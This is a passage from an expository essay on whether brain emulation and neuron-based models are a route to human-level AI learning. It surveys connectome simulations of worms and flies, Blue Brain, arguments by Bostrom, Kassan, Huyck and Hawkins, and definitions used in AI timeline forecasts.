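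Two ordinary units can compute XOR, so the XOR result doesn't show that networks of simple units lack anything either. A dendrite that computes XOR only reduces the number of units needed. If each cortical neuron really did the work of 900 units, a network of simple units could still match the cortex, but it would need far more units than the cortex has neurons. The finding is therefore relevant to how far away human-level machines are.

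A better argument for detail is that it might help networks learn from fewer examples. In the network that imitates a neuron, only the first layer corresponds to synapses, which experience can change. The cell's shape and ion channels fix the deeper layers. Evolution may have settled on fixed layers that help an animal learn from few examples, and Beniaguev and his co-authors suggest borrowing this arrangement for AI. Building such a network would test whether it learns from less data than an ordinary one of the same size.

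### Spaun

Spaun, which Chris Eliasmith and his colleagues at the University of Waterloo described in 2012, is the best-known attempt to produce a range of behaviour with simple spiking neurons. It has 2.5 million integrate-and-fire neurons, in groups that correspond to parts of the brain. It receives small images through a simulated eye and writes its answers with a simulated arm. It can do eight tasks, including recognising handwritten digits, repeating a list, counting, completing patterns like those in intelligence tests, and learning which of several choices brings the most reward. Like people, it recalls the beginning and end of a list more accurately than the middle.

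Spaun learned very little of what it does. Its designers chose what each group of neurons should represent, then calculated the weights that would make the group compute the required function. To bind an item to its place in a list, they used a compressed form of Smolensky's tensor product that does not need more units for each binding. The model shows that spiking neurons can carry out structured, symbol-like operations if someone calculates the weights first, but it cannot learn a task beyond its original eight.

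In 2016 the same group replaced some of Spaun's neurons with many-compartment models to make BioSpaun, which recognised digits, remembered lists and counted about as well as Spaun. They then simulated tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks sodium channels, and this changed the model's behaviour. The model needed the added detail to predict the drug's effects, but not to do the tasks. This is more direct evidence of how much detail a model needs than the amount of computation required to imitate a cell. However, the designers had fitted the detailed neurons to the same functions as the simple ones, so the experiment could not show whether using dendrites differently would help.

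### The worm

Whole brain emulation aims to copy a particular brain, whereas Spaun is a design for a brain in general. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as an emulation only if it produces the original's behaviour through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. They contrast this with a language model trained on someone's diary. If a user asks about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the language model will probably make something up, but an emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing.

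The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a millimetre long and has about 300 neurons. Its wiring diagram, or connectome, has been available since 1986. John White and his colleagues spent 15 years tracing it by hand from slices of several worms, and they found about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells.

Forty years later nobody has a model that does everything the worm does. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that started in 2011, connected model neurons to a simulated body and made it crawl, but signals went only from the neurons to the body, so the simulated worm could not sense anything. BAAIWorm, from 2024, sends signals both ways. It has 136 neurons, each divided into many compartments, and uses 14 types of ion channel. Its makers checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings and adjusted the connections until the network's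 activity resembled that of real worms. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical. Real worms also learn which smells go with food, avoid dangerous temperatures and sleep.

The wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans leaves out too much to predict how signals travel between its neurons. In 2023 Francesco Randi and his colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often didn't follow the anatomical connections, because neurons also release small proteins called neuropeptides that act on cells beyond the synapse. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues no simulation includes any of them. The wiring also varies between worms, and two of the same age and sex can differ in as many as 40% to 50% of their synaptic connections.

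In 2024, Quilee Simeon and his colleagues tried the opposite approach, ignoring both wiring and biophysics. They trained ordinary artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the best network could predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. The researchers estimated that predicting it for two minutes would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

### The fruit fly

The fly has hundreds of times as many neurons, yet much cruder models of it have done surprisingly well. In 2024 a consortium published the connectome of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and his colleagues turned most of it into an integrate-and-fire network. They set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses and its sign by the likely neurotransmitter. They fitted only one number, the effect of a single synapse, and used the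 same value everywhere. They chose it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons were stimulated at 100 spikes a second, a neuron that extends the fly's proboscis fired at about 80% of its maximum rate.

The model then predicted which neurons respond to different tastes or to touching the antennae, and what happens when an experimenter silences or activates particular cells. Of 164 predictions that the team compared with experiments on real flies, 91% were correct. This accuracy with one shared number suggests that, for some behaviour, the wiring matters much more than the differences between individual cells. But the tests covered only feeding and grooming, which rely on well-understood circuits close to the senses and muscles. The model's neurons are also silent until someone stimulates them, and the model has no gap junctions and does not learn.

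In the same year, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues combined a connectome with machine learning. They modelled about 45,000 neurons of the fly's visual system as simple units without spikes and connected them as in the real fly. This was in effect a connectionist network whose architecture came from an animal. They then trained it to detect motion in film clips by adjusting the unknown properties of each cell type. After training, the model's neurons had many of the response preferences measured in living flies, including the direction of movement to which particular cells respond. The results depended strongly on having the right wiring and on correctly setting which connections were excitatory and which inhibitory.

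In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected an integrate-and-fire model of the female fly's brain to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) credits the system with 91% behavioural accuracy. Shiu's team obtained that figure for a model without a body, so it probably doesn't measure how well the simulated fly moves. The model has no rules for changing its synapses and cannot form a memory. Lifelike movement is weak evidence that a fly's wiring is producing it. In 2025 Roman Vaxenburg and his colleagues published a simulated fly that walks and flies realistically under the control of an ordinary trained network with no fly wiring.

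The first complete map of a male fly's central nervous system came out on 3 September 2026. It has 166,700 neurons and includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, so researchers can follow connections from the senses through the brain to the neurons that drive the muscles. Checking the tracing took 44 person-years, according to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* (2026). Two days later a graduate student, working with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had connected a simulation of the nervous system to a flying character in the video game Minecraft, and other programmers soon connected it to Doom and Beat Saber. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of these demonstrations with available code did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber player had been overtrained on one piece of music and made little use of its visual input.

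A model from the Janelia research campus in Virginia goes further towards a full loop. 许 (2026), in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, reports that researchers linked each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to the neurons that carry their signals. When they prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, a group of neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord showed patterns like those in living flies. Activating these neurons while the digital fly walked forwards made it turn.

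### Markram's ten years

Blue Brain took the opposite approach from Shiu's team. It modelled cells in great detail, but its researchers had to infer the wiring. Its director, Markram, made his ten-year promise at the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford in July 2009, saying "we can do it in 10 years".

By 2015 Blue Brain had published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons in a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. Its largest detailed model, published in 2024 and also based on the rat, has 4.2 million neurons of 60 shapes and 14.2 billion synapses. That is about one neuron for every 20,000 in a human brain. Each neuron has many compartments, and researchers tuned its ion channels until it fired like real neurons in a dish. The model reproduced spontaneous activity, the timing of responses to whisker touches to within milliseconds, and the effects of switching off selected cells. The project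 closed at the end of 2024.

Markram's promise depended on money, and the Human Brain Project, which he conceived, received much of it. The project started in 2013 as a ten-year European programme with a planned budget of about a billion euros. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter against its aims and management, and Markram lost control of it the following year. It ended in 2023 after spending roughly €600 million. It had produced brain atlases, software and shared computing services, but had not simulated a human brain.

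The greater obstacle was that nobody had a map of the synapses. Blue Brain instead grew artificial neurons in a simulated block of tissue, connected them where their branches came close, and removed connections until the density was right. Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist and critic of the project, objected that this gives a brain that is only statistically realistic. Matching recorded activity does not make up for the missing map, because very different settings of the cells and synapses can produce similar activity. Dettmers criticised brain simulations in general on more practical grounds. He wrote that a simulated visual system would help measure progress towards brain-like AI if it could recognise the photographs in ImageNet, but that resembling recorded signals does not show what the signals are for.

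If only the number of neurons matters, a simulated human brain arrived only about four years late. In 2023 Wenlian Lu and his colleagues in China described the Digital Twin Brain, which has 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran on about 14,000 graphics processors, 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. After they fitted it to one set of brain scans, its activity in the cortex correlated with those scans at 0.75. But its wiring came from scans that divide the brain into cubes three millimetres wide, each holding about two million neurons on average. Its neurons are also the simple kind that Markram dismissed when IBM announced its cat-scale simulation. Computers can now run a network of this size, so hardware alone does not explain why nobody has emulated a human brain.

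### From a wiring map to a working brain

A connectome made with an electron microscope shows which neurons are connected and how large their synapses are. It shows little about the receptors at each synapse or the ion channels in each cell, which determine how strongly and quickly a signal acts. Some of this may be possible to infer from structure. In 2021 Simone Holler and her colleagues recorded from pairs of connected cells in slices of mouse cortex, examined the same synapses under an electron microscope, and found that larger synapses were reliably stronger. Nobody has yet shown that such relationships are accurate enough to supply the missing details for a whole brain.

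A single map also doesn't contain the rules by which synapses change. A model built from one can start with whatever the animal had learned when it died, at least as far as the anatomy records it, but it needs a separate theory of learning to acquire anything new. This is the most serious gap for anyone interested in human-level learning. Current models also largely leave out neuromodulators such as dopamine, which change how whole circuits respond. Even the whole-brain fly simulations that existed when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote had no resting state, in which all neurons are active at their natural background level.

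To fill these gaps, modellers need recordings from living animals. No one has yet recorded the individual spikes of more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. The closest attempts cover about 80% of the brain of a larval zebrafish and half of the worm's neurons, with methods too slow to follow most spikes. In a mouse, deeper tissue scatters too much light for microscopes to reach every cell, and Zanichelli and colleagues see no technology that will solve this soon.

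Researchers also lack a complete map of any mammal's brain. The largest piece of mouse brain they have reconstructed in this detail is a cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole. In a similar piece of human cortex, they had fully checked only 104 neurons out of about 16,000 cells. Imaging an entire human brain within ten years at current speeds would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. But costs are falling quickly. Reconstructing a neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. In 2025, Michał Januszewski and his colleagues reported an AI system that made checking mouse neurons 84 times faster.

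Zanichelli and colleagues recommend working on small animals first. Researchers would measure wiring, molecules and activity in the same individual worm, fish or fly, and find out by experiment which details a faithful model needs. They could then use the results to infer how mammalian neurons behave from their structure. This order is sensible because the necessary level of detail is still unknown. In their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ operations per second, depending on the level of detail, and the 2025 report still calls the requirement "radically uncertain".

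## The argument that general intelligence should be built from model neurons

Nobody knows how much detail a working copy of a brain would need, but many researchers have argued that copying one is still the best plan. Their argument has four premises:

1. The human brain is the only known system with general intelligence.
2. Its abilities come from its neurons, their connections and the way they learn.
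3. A machine that copied these would therefore have the same abilities.
4. No other method comes with this assurance.

They conclude that anyone who wants a generally intelligent machine should build it from model neurons.

The argument can conclude that model neurons are a possible route to general intelligence, the surest route, or the only one. The first conclusion follows from the brain's existence. The second requires a comparison with every rival method, and the third cannot be established from a single example of intelligence. Christian Huyck, a computer scientist at Middlesex University, stated the argument most clearly in *Developing Artificial Intelligence by Modelling the Brain*, a paper from about 2003. He granted that any system able to run any program might also become intelligent. He called the brain the best route because a vast effort had failed to solve the problem, and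 because researchers knew a great deal about human intelligence and very little about any other kind.

The argument is weakest where it infers from the brain's existence that a copy would work. That inference holds only for a copy that includes everything relevant, and nobody can build one. Huyck himself imagined a robot with neurons in hardware, wired according to the best neurobiology, and thought it "probably would not work" because the neuron model or the wiring would contain mistakes. In practice, anyone following the argument would build a partial copy, which would have to be tested by experiment like any other design.

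Tsimenidis (2020), in *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks*, complained that connectionists treat human intelligence as proof of their thesis and infer that their networks' faults must be minor and temporary. He was right that this inference doesn't follow. He also wrote that progress was starting to level off and that neural networks could not grasp a relation such as "John is father to Mary". Language models have since proved him wrong about both.

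### Bostrom's list

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the best-known version of the argument in 1997, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He doubted that projects such as CYC, a huge encyclopedia of facts and rules typed in by hand, would persuade sceptics. He preferred a machine that learns as a child does. Building one by imitating the brain, he wrote, would require fast enough hardware, the right learning rules, an adequate initial architecture and a rich flow of sensory input.

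Bostrom thought engineers could probably replace neurons with simple standard elements. He expected them to use the brain's basic principles "without necessarily modelling the brain in any biologically realistic way", and he presented imitating the brain as one approach among several.

Hardware improved roughly as he expected, but he was wrong about what would matter in learning rules. He wrote that backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well", because training time rose steeply with size. This was a fair description of the 1990s, but in 2012 AlexNet, with about 650,000 units, learned by backpropagation. He also objected that the method needs a correct answer for every output unit, which is seldom available in the world. Language models get these answers automatically from text. They have tens of thousands of output units, one for each word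 or word fragment, and the next word in the text determines which should have been active.

Bostrom thought that the brain probably used very few learning rules, perhaps two or three, and that researchers were not far from knowing them. Hebbian learning would be one, and learning from reward another. Nearly thirty years later, neuroscientists still disagree about how the brain assigns credit to its synapses, and engineers have gone ahead without an answer by using the method he had set aside.

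Bostrom considered the initial architecture a more serious problem, because imitation could be hopelessly difficult if every mental ability depended on its own complicated inborn circuit. He gave several reasons to doubt that abilities work this way. When experimenters redirected visual signals to the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, it became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. The cortex also looks much the same across regions and even across species, and the human line separated from other apes too recently for much specific knowledge to have evolved in the human cortex. Whales and dolphins have larger cortices than people but no comparable language. He suggested that a small difference might explain this, such as an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships.

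The success of the transformer supports his guess that a general learner needs little built-in knowledge of each subject, since much the same design handles text, images and sound. But engineers did not arrive at that design by studying newborn brains. Some neuroscientists also reject the guess as an account of animals. In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, Anthony Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022) point out that animals are born with most of the skills they need or acquire them after very little experience, because evolution has supplied much of what they would otherwise have to learn. The ferret experiments are consistent with this, since one part of the cortex can take over another's function without the newborn brain being blank. If Zador and his colleagues are right, a copy of the brain's neurons and learning rules would still lack much of what makes animals quick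 learners.

Bostrom thought sensory input was the easy requirement, since cameras, microphones, touch sensors and robot limbs already existed. It turned out to be less necessary than he thought for some abilities, such as writing, which GPT-3 learned without any senses. Other abilities have been much harder to learn from sensory input than he expected. Robots with excellent cameras still handle unfamiliar objects clumsily, because receiving data is only a small part of learning to act on it.

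Bostrom's "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough about the brain by 2012. AlexNet began a new era in machine learning that year, and its convolutional design traced back to studies of the cat's visual cortex in the 1960s. But nobody had discovered the brain's learning rules by then. Backpropagation achieved useful large-scale learning first, though it had looked unpromising and nothing in biology guaranteed that it would work.

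### Kassan's synapses

Sceptics can start from the same premises and conclude that the goal is out of reach, as the computer scientist Peter Kassan did in a 2006 essay in the magazine *Skeptic*. He was responding to news that Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot handheld computer, had founded a company to build intelligent machines on principles from neuroscience. Kassan wrote that there was "no hope" of modelling how the brain works without a detailed chemical model of the synapse, and that nobody had managed to model even the 300 or so neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. He rejected symbolic AI and robotics for other reasons, and concluded that human-level AI was a mirage.

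Kassan also estimated that the cortex was at least 600 billion times as complex as the most elaborate artificial network of the time. This figure seems to come from three numbers. He took the cortex to have 10¹⁵ synapses and each synapse to need at least 10,000 numbers to describe it, which makes 10¹⁹ numbers. He gave an artificial network at most 17 million connections, with one number for each:

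10¹⁹ ÷ 17,000,000 ≈ 600 billion

Kassan's figure of 17 million connections looks like a slip. He described three layers of 64 units, with every unit connected to every unit in the next layer and the output units connected to one another. That makes about 12,000 connections, whereas 64 × 64 × 64 × 64 is about 17 million. Correcting the slip would make the gap far larger. But he also underestimated the size of networks, since Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense model already had 211,600 weights in 1986.

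More seriously, this ratio is a poor measure of ability. By Kassan's count, the cortex is still nearly 60 million times as complicated as GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. Yet GPT-3 wrote fluent prose, although Kassan had described natural language as "thus far an insurmountable barrier" for AI. A machine can evidently learn to write without most of what the 10,000 numbers per synapse describe. The worm is more direct evidence, because language models have advanced even though no model yet reproduces everything the worm does.

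Kassan also calculated that a simulation with one line of code for each synapse would be 25 million times as long as Microsoft Windows and contain about 20 trillion errors. The distinction between program and data, which he considered unimportant here, is what makes large networks practical. The same few hundred lines of code can define and train a basic transformer with a million weights or a billion, because training sets the weights and programmers don't have to write them.

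The same mistake affects his argument about language. Kassan used an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which a committee denies a group a parade permit either "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated violence". To tell who "they" are, a reader has to know something about committees and demonstrators, and Kassan thought the knowledge required might be unlimited. He was right that a program needs such knowledge, but he did not expect a program to learn it by predicting words.

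His objection that networks are hard to test and correct has lasted better. Even an 8-by-8 grid of black or white squares has more than 18 billion billion possible patterns, so nobody can test a network on all its inputs. When a network does something wrong, nobody can find a faulty line of code and correct it. Developers of language models have the same difficulty and usually respond with further training.

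Language models are evidence mainly against the premise that other methods lack promise. They are also a counterexample to Kassan's stronger assumption that a network without realistic synapses could not master language. They do not show that copying a brain would fail, and whether the brain is still the only general intelligence depends on what "general" means. A defender of the argument can reply that these models are also networks of units, but that supports connectionism, not building from realistic neurons. The development of language models relied less on knowledge of how the brain works than on the trillions of words that people had written.

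### Feathers and levels

Kassan compared AI unfavourably with aviation. Fifty years after the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 there were jets, helicopters and regular airline services, while fifty years of AI had produced "nothing but promises and failures". People more often use the history of flight to argue against copying brains. In 1900 birds were proof that something heavier than air could fly, and their feathers and muscles clearly made it possible. An argument with the same four premises would have recommended building artificial birds, but aeroplanes have wings that don't flap and have no feathers.

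The Wrights did learn from birds, which twist their wings to keep their balance. They could tell what was worth copying because they could measure the lift on a model wing in a wind tunnel, separately from everything else a bird does. Researchers have no such agreed measure for intelligence, so it is harder for them to tell which features of the brain are worth copying. The comparison with flight shows that a copy of the brain may not be necessary, but researchers can't use it to decide what to leave out.

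The neuroscientist David Marr used the comparison too. In his 1982 book *Vision* he wrote that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons was like trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers. He distinguished three levels at which to explain an information-processing system:

- the computation: what the system works out, and why
- the algorithm: the representations and steps it uses
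- the implementation: the physical parts that carry out the steps

A pocket calculator and a person with a pencil can both add, using different algorithms and different parts. The premise that the brain's abilities come from its neurons is true at the level of implementation, just as a spreadsheet's abilities come from transistors. But anyone who wanted a second spreadsheet would copy the program. If thinking depends on the brain's algorithms, engineers need to copy those algorithms but can run them on whatever parts they like.

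The levels are sometimes hard to separate. Zador and his co-authors attribute the brain's low energy use to both its algorithms and their implementation. At the level of algorithms, the brain handles sequences with loops in its circuits, whereas a transformer compares many positions in a text with one another. At the level of implementation, a neuron uses several orders of magnitude more energy when it spikes than when it is silent, and even a very active neuron rarely spikes in more than a tenth of all milliseconds. Engineers may therefore have to imitate spikes to match the brain's energy use, but this is no reason to think that the brain's abilities depend on them.

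### Huyck's case for staying close

Huyck's reason for copying neurons was that it narrows the search for a learning machine, not that it is certain to succeed. In his Middlesex University lecture slide *Keep in Touch with Reality*, he wrote that "the problem space is enormous and we need ways of focusing". There are countless possible learning machines, and known facts about neurons rule most of them out. The argument requires only that designs similar to the brain are more likely to work than designs chosen at random, so the copy need not be complete.

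He used the term "neural network" only for models meant to reproduce the behaviour of neurons, and called models merely inspired by neurons "connectionist systems". In *A Neuropsychological Framework for Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2008), he and Hina Ghalib warned that connectionist systems could easily develop properties that human thought does not have. One example was the Hopfield network, whose connections run equally in both directions. This makes its mathematics tractable but is not how neurons connect. The network also settles into a stable state and stays there, whereas people move on to the next thought.

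Huyck also thought that ordinary feedforward networks were a dead end because each new task needed a new network. Another of his slides, Middlesex University's *The Failure of Sub-Symbolic AI*, adds that there was no sound way to combine these networks into larger systems. Both criticisms were reasonable at the time. A single language model now translates, writes programs and answers questions about medicine, so these criticisms are no longer a reason to prefer realistic neurons.

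His own model neurons were not very realistic either. They were leaky integrate-and-fire cells that fired less readily with use and ran in steps of 10 milliseconds, which let him ignore the delay at each synapse and the pause after each spike. He admitted that his group had "back-tracked on neural reality" because it took so much computation to simulate. Like other connectionists, he had to choose which details to leave out before he knew which ones mattered.

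His group used these neurons to build agents called CABots, short for "cell assembly robots". In some versions, a cell assembly was a group of five neurons, each connected to the other four, so that once all five had fired they kept one another firing. The researchers used these groups as switches and combined them into circuits that parsed simple commands and made plans. One CABot could "turn toward the pyramid" in a virtual world. Another understood five commands in a world that contained one blue box. *CABots and Other Neural Agents* (Huyck and Mitchell, 2018) describes the agents' learning as extremely simple. A more recent system called NEMO also uses spiking neurons, cell assemblies and Hebbian learning. According to CBMM's *The Simplest Neural Model and a Hypothesis for Language*, it can parse a small part of English.

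Huyck's goal was a machine that could pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. By 2018, he and Ian Mitchell had conceded that it was "quite difficult" to argue that such a machine must follow the human neural model, and they expected that non-neural systems would eventually pass. But they thought it unlikely that any system would pass within ten years. They believed a machine would first need rich experience of an environment. For example, it could not look up whether crocodiles are good at the steeplechase and would have to work out the answer from how crocodiles move.

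Less than seven years later, Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had judges talk for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges took it for the human 73% of the time, significantly more often than they chose the real person. Llama 3.1 with the same instructions scored 56%. Huyck and Mitchell had in mind an open-ended conversation rather than a five-minute one, but a text-trained transformer had still come much closer to their goal than any agent built from spiking neurons.

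### NeuroAI

Researchers who make versions of this argument today call their programme NeuroAI, and most of them ask for less biological detail than Huyck did. In the 2022 paper, Zador and 26 co-authors, including Hawkins and the deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to match a real one. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees. Researchers would begin with the abilities of worms and work up through flies, fish and rodents to primates. The reasoning is that perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years and abstract thought appeared very recently, so a machine with an animal's skills would be most of the way to human intelligence.

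Language models and mathematical proofs by AI suggest that machines need not follow this order. The paper also listed AI's weaknesses in reasoning and common sense, and noted that no AI had passed the Turing test, less than three years before Jones and Bergen's experiment. Its claim about physical skill has held up much better. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that AI now solves open problems in mathematics, but observe that no existing system can enter an unfamiliar kitchen, separate an egg and make an omelette.

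The 2026 paper, which grew out of a workshop of about seventy people in August 2025, names three gaps that its authors do not expect scale alone to close:

- *Acting in the physical world.* Animals' bodies and brains evolved together, so the body does part of the work. Springy tendons store and release energy without instructions from the brain, and a human fingertip has about 240 touch receptors per square centimetre. Separate teams usually design a robot's body and its controller.
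- *Learning after training.* A doctor learns from every patient, but the weights of most AI systems stay fixed until developers train them again. The authors recommend learning at several speeds, with signals like those of dopamine to control when it happens.
- *Energy and data.* Training GPT-3 took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours, enough to run a 20-watt brain for about 5,700 years.

All three gaps are real, but some are narrower than they look. Language models can already apply new facts from a prompt, though they lose those facts when the conversation ends unless something stores them. The energy comparison leaves out the energy used over the course of the brain's evolution, and that millions of people can share one trained network. The physical gap is the best evidence for the programme, because roboticists have been trying to close it for decades. But it is evidence only that current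 methods are missing something, and studying animals may or may not be the quickest way to find out what.

The 2022 paper also argues from history, tracing perceptrons, convolutional networks, reinforcement learning and attention to discoveries about brains. The first two cases are strong. The paper describes the link to attention as loose and concedes that much of current machine learning builds on findings that are decades old. None of these advances required a more realistic neuron. Engineers borrowed arrangements and principles from brains and ran them on ordinary units, much as Marr's distinction would suggest.

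Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) give a new version of the old first premise in a longer report on the same workshop, also titled *NeuroAI and Beyond*. They point out that the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies, and they hypothesise that a body is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. But every agreed example is also alive and made of cells, so the examples cannot show which of these shared features matters. Fellous and colleagues accept that language models may already have "simulated" general intelligence, but say that a body may be the key to the "actual" kind. Unless they name a task that distinguishes the two, no result could count against their hypothesis.

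The case for NeuroAI is more convincing than the earlier arguments because it is more modest. The 2026 paper presents the programme as a complement to industry's work, with ideas that will be ready whether current methods stall "in three years or in fifteen", and accepts that scaling may continue to bring gains. It claims that brains are a good source of ideas for addressing particular weaknesses, which could be true even if another route reaches general intelligence first. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) similarly suggests that studying the brain's great variety of cells could help improve AI.

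### Hawkins's cortical columns

Hawkins has the most specific theory of what to copy. It starts from the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's idea that the cortex consists of many copies of one basic circuit, the cortical column. In Hawkins's Thousand Brains Theory, each column learns models of whole objects by combining what a small patch of skin or retina senses with information about how that patch is moving. The column stores each feature at a position in a reference frame, a set of coordinates attached to the object. Columns that sense different parts of an object then vote on what it is. *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (2025) extends the theory to the long-range connections of the cortex, which it describes as a "heterarchy". Regions pass information up a hierarchy but also work in parallel, each with its own direct inputs and outputs.

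The company that Kassan criticised, Numenta, turned this work into a separate non-profit organisation, the Thousand Brains Project, in January 2025, with Hawkins as an adviser and board member. Its first system is called Monty, after Mountcastle. Monty recognises an object as follows:

1. A sensor examines a small patch of the surface and reports its position, orientation, curvature and colour.
2. Monty lists the objects it knows, with the places and rotations that would fit this patch.
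3. The sensor moves, and Monty works out what each hypothesis predicts at the new position.
4. Hypotheses gain evidence when their predictions match and lose it when they don't.
5. If two objects remain likely, Monty can choose a movement that separates them. To tell a mug from a soup can, it looks where the handle should be.
6. Monty stops when one hypothesis is far enough ahead.

Leadholm, Clay and colleagues published the first measurements of Monty's performance in *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025). They showed Monty 77 household objects in a simulator, each from 14 angles. It identified 98.6% correctly at the angles it had seen and 93.0% at new random angles. When the researchers added noise, used new angles and made every surface the same blue, it identified 73.1%. After a single view of each object, its accuracy was about 50%, compared with 1.3% for guessing. A vision transformer trained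 from scratch on the same views, with 75 passes over them, reached about 30%.

Monty also learned the objects one after another with little forgetting, while the transformer largely overwrote what it had learned. Training Monty took about 528 million times less computation than training a transformer that matched its accuracy, because that transformer had first trained on 14 million photographs.

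These are striking results for quick and continual learning, but the comparison favours Monty in some ways. Its designers built three-dimensional space into it, while the transformer had to learn about space from flat images with an added depth channel. The 14 million photographs also taught the transformer to recognise more than 21,000 classes of object, so most of its training computation went towards abilities that the test did not measure. Monty stores each object separately, which protects old memories but makes recognition slower as the number of objects grows. Leadholm and colleagues reply that Monty is still much smaller, with about 4 million stored values against the transformer's 86 million. They say it resists forgetting because each lesson changes only the relevant part of a model.

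Monty is also not built from model neurons. Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins write in *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) that there is no need to simulate spikes. Monty's learning is "Hebbian-like" only in that it links a feature to a position when both are present. If the approach succeeds, it will support copying the organisation of the cortex without needing to copy its cells.

The published tests so far cover only single, motionless objects in a simulator. Monty could not yet represent moving objects or act on the world to change it, and Leadholm and colleagues had not yet tested how it learns objects made of other objects. The Thousand Brains Project's *2026/04* (2026) progress review reports better modelling of these composite objects and a working prototype in a physics simulator. Kassan was right to doubt that Hawkins's approach would soon produce human-level intelligence, but he wrongly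 assumed that engineers could not build a network that mastered language without modelling the brain.

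## What human-level learning means and how near current systems are

When people ask whether a machine can learn as well as a human, they may have any of four abilities in mind:

- doing what skilled adults do, however the machine came to be able to do it
- picking up a new skill from a few examples or a little practice
- continuing to learn for years while keeping earlier skills
- learning from the world as a child does, by watching, handling things and talking to people

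Human-level learning, in the strict sense, is the ability to acquire new skills and knowledge as broadly as a person does and from as little experience. A machine could do every adult's job without having this ability. Current systems do much skilled adult work, and the best now learn unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than people. But they need vastly more data than people do before they can learn this way, and they retain little of what they learn while working.

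### Turing's child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) saw learning as the practical way for a machine to reach adult performance. He proposed that programmers simulate a child's mind instead of an adult's and then educate it. He supposed that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that the mechanism would be easy to program. As a first approximation, he expected the machine's education to take about as much work as a human child's.

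Turing thought the machine could learn without a child's body. It could do without legs and perhaps without eyes, because Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, had shown that education is possible whenever teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. He also compared the machine's initial design to heredity and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection, and he hoped the experimenter would work faster than evolution.

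Language models fit his description of the mechanism well. A short program defines the model, and the model's weights contain no knowledge before training. But its education is very different from a child's, because it involves more text than thousands of people could read in their lifetimes.

### The targets in forecasts

Most forecasts are about adult performance, and the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) has had more than one meaning. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, quotes Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's definition, a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The main surveys of AI researchers now ask about unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is much stricter, since a machine that falls short on one task doesn't qualify. Muehlhauser suggested a testable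 version, in which the machine must match the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations on the US government's list, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost.

The surveys also ask about full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so this should arrive at about the same time as HLMI. Yet *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the 2023 survey the median date for full automation was 69 years later. The survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, although the paper describes full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Perhaps respondents find it easier to imagine a machine doing any given task than a machine replacing every surgeon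 and plumber.

"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is an even looser term. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Sarma and colleagues require only that systems match people at most such work. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This last definition is the closest to human-level learning in the strict sense.

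A system that proves open conjectures but has trained on far more text than any person reads meets some of these definitions and not others. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes such a system, GPT-5.6 Sol, which proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a 1970s problem about covering every link of a network exactly twice with loops.

| Target | Limit on training? | Verdict on the theorem prover |
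|---|---|---|
| HLMI (Müller and Bostrom) | None | Depends on the other professions |
| HLMI (Muehlhauser) | Six months | Depends on the other occupations and on when the six months start |
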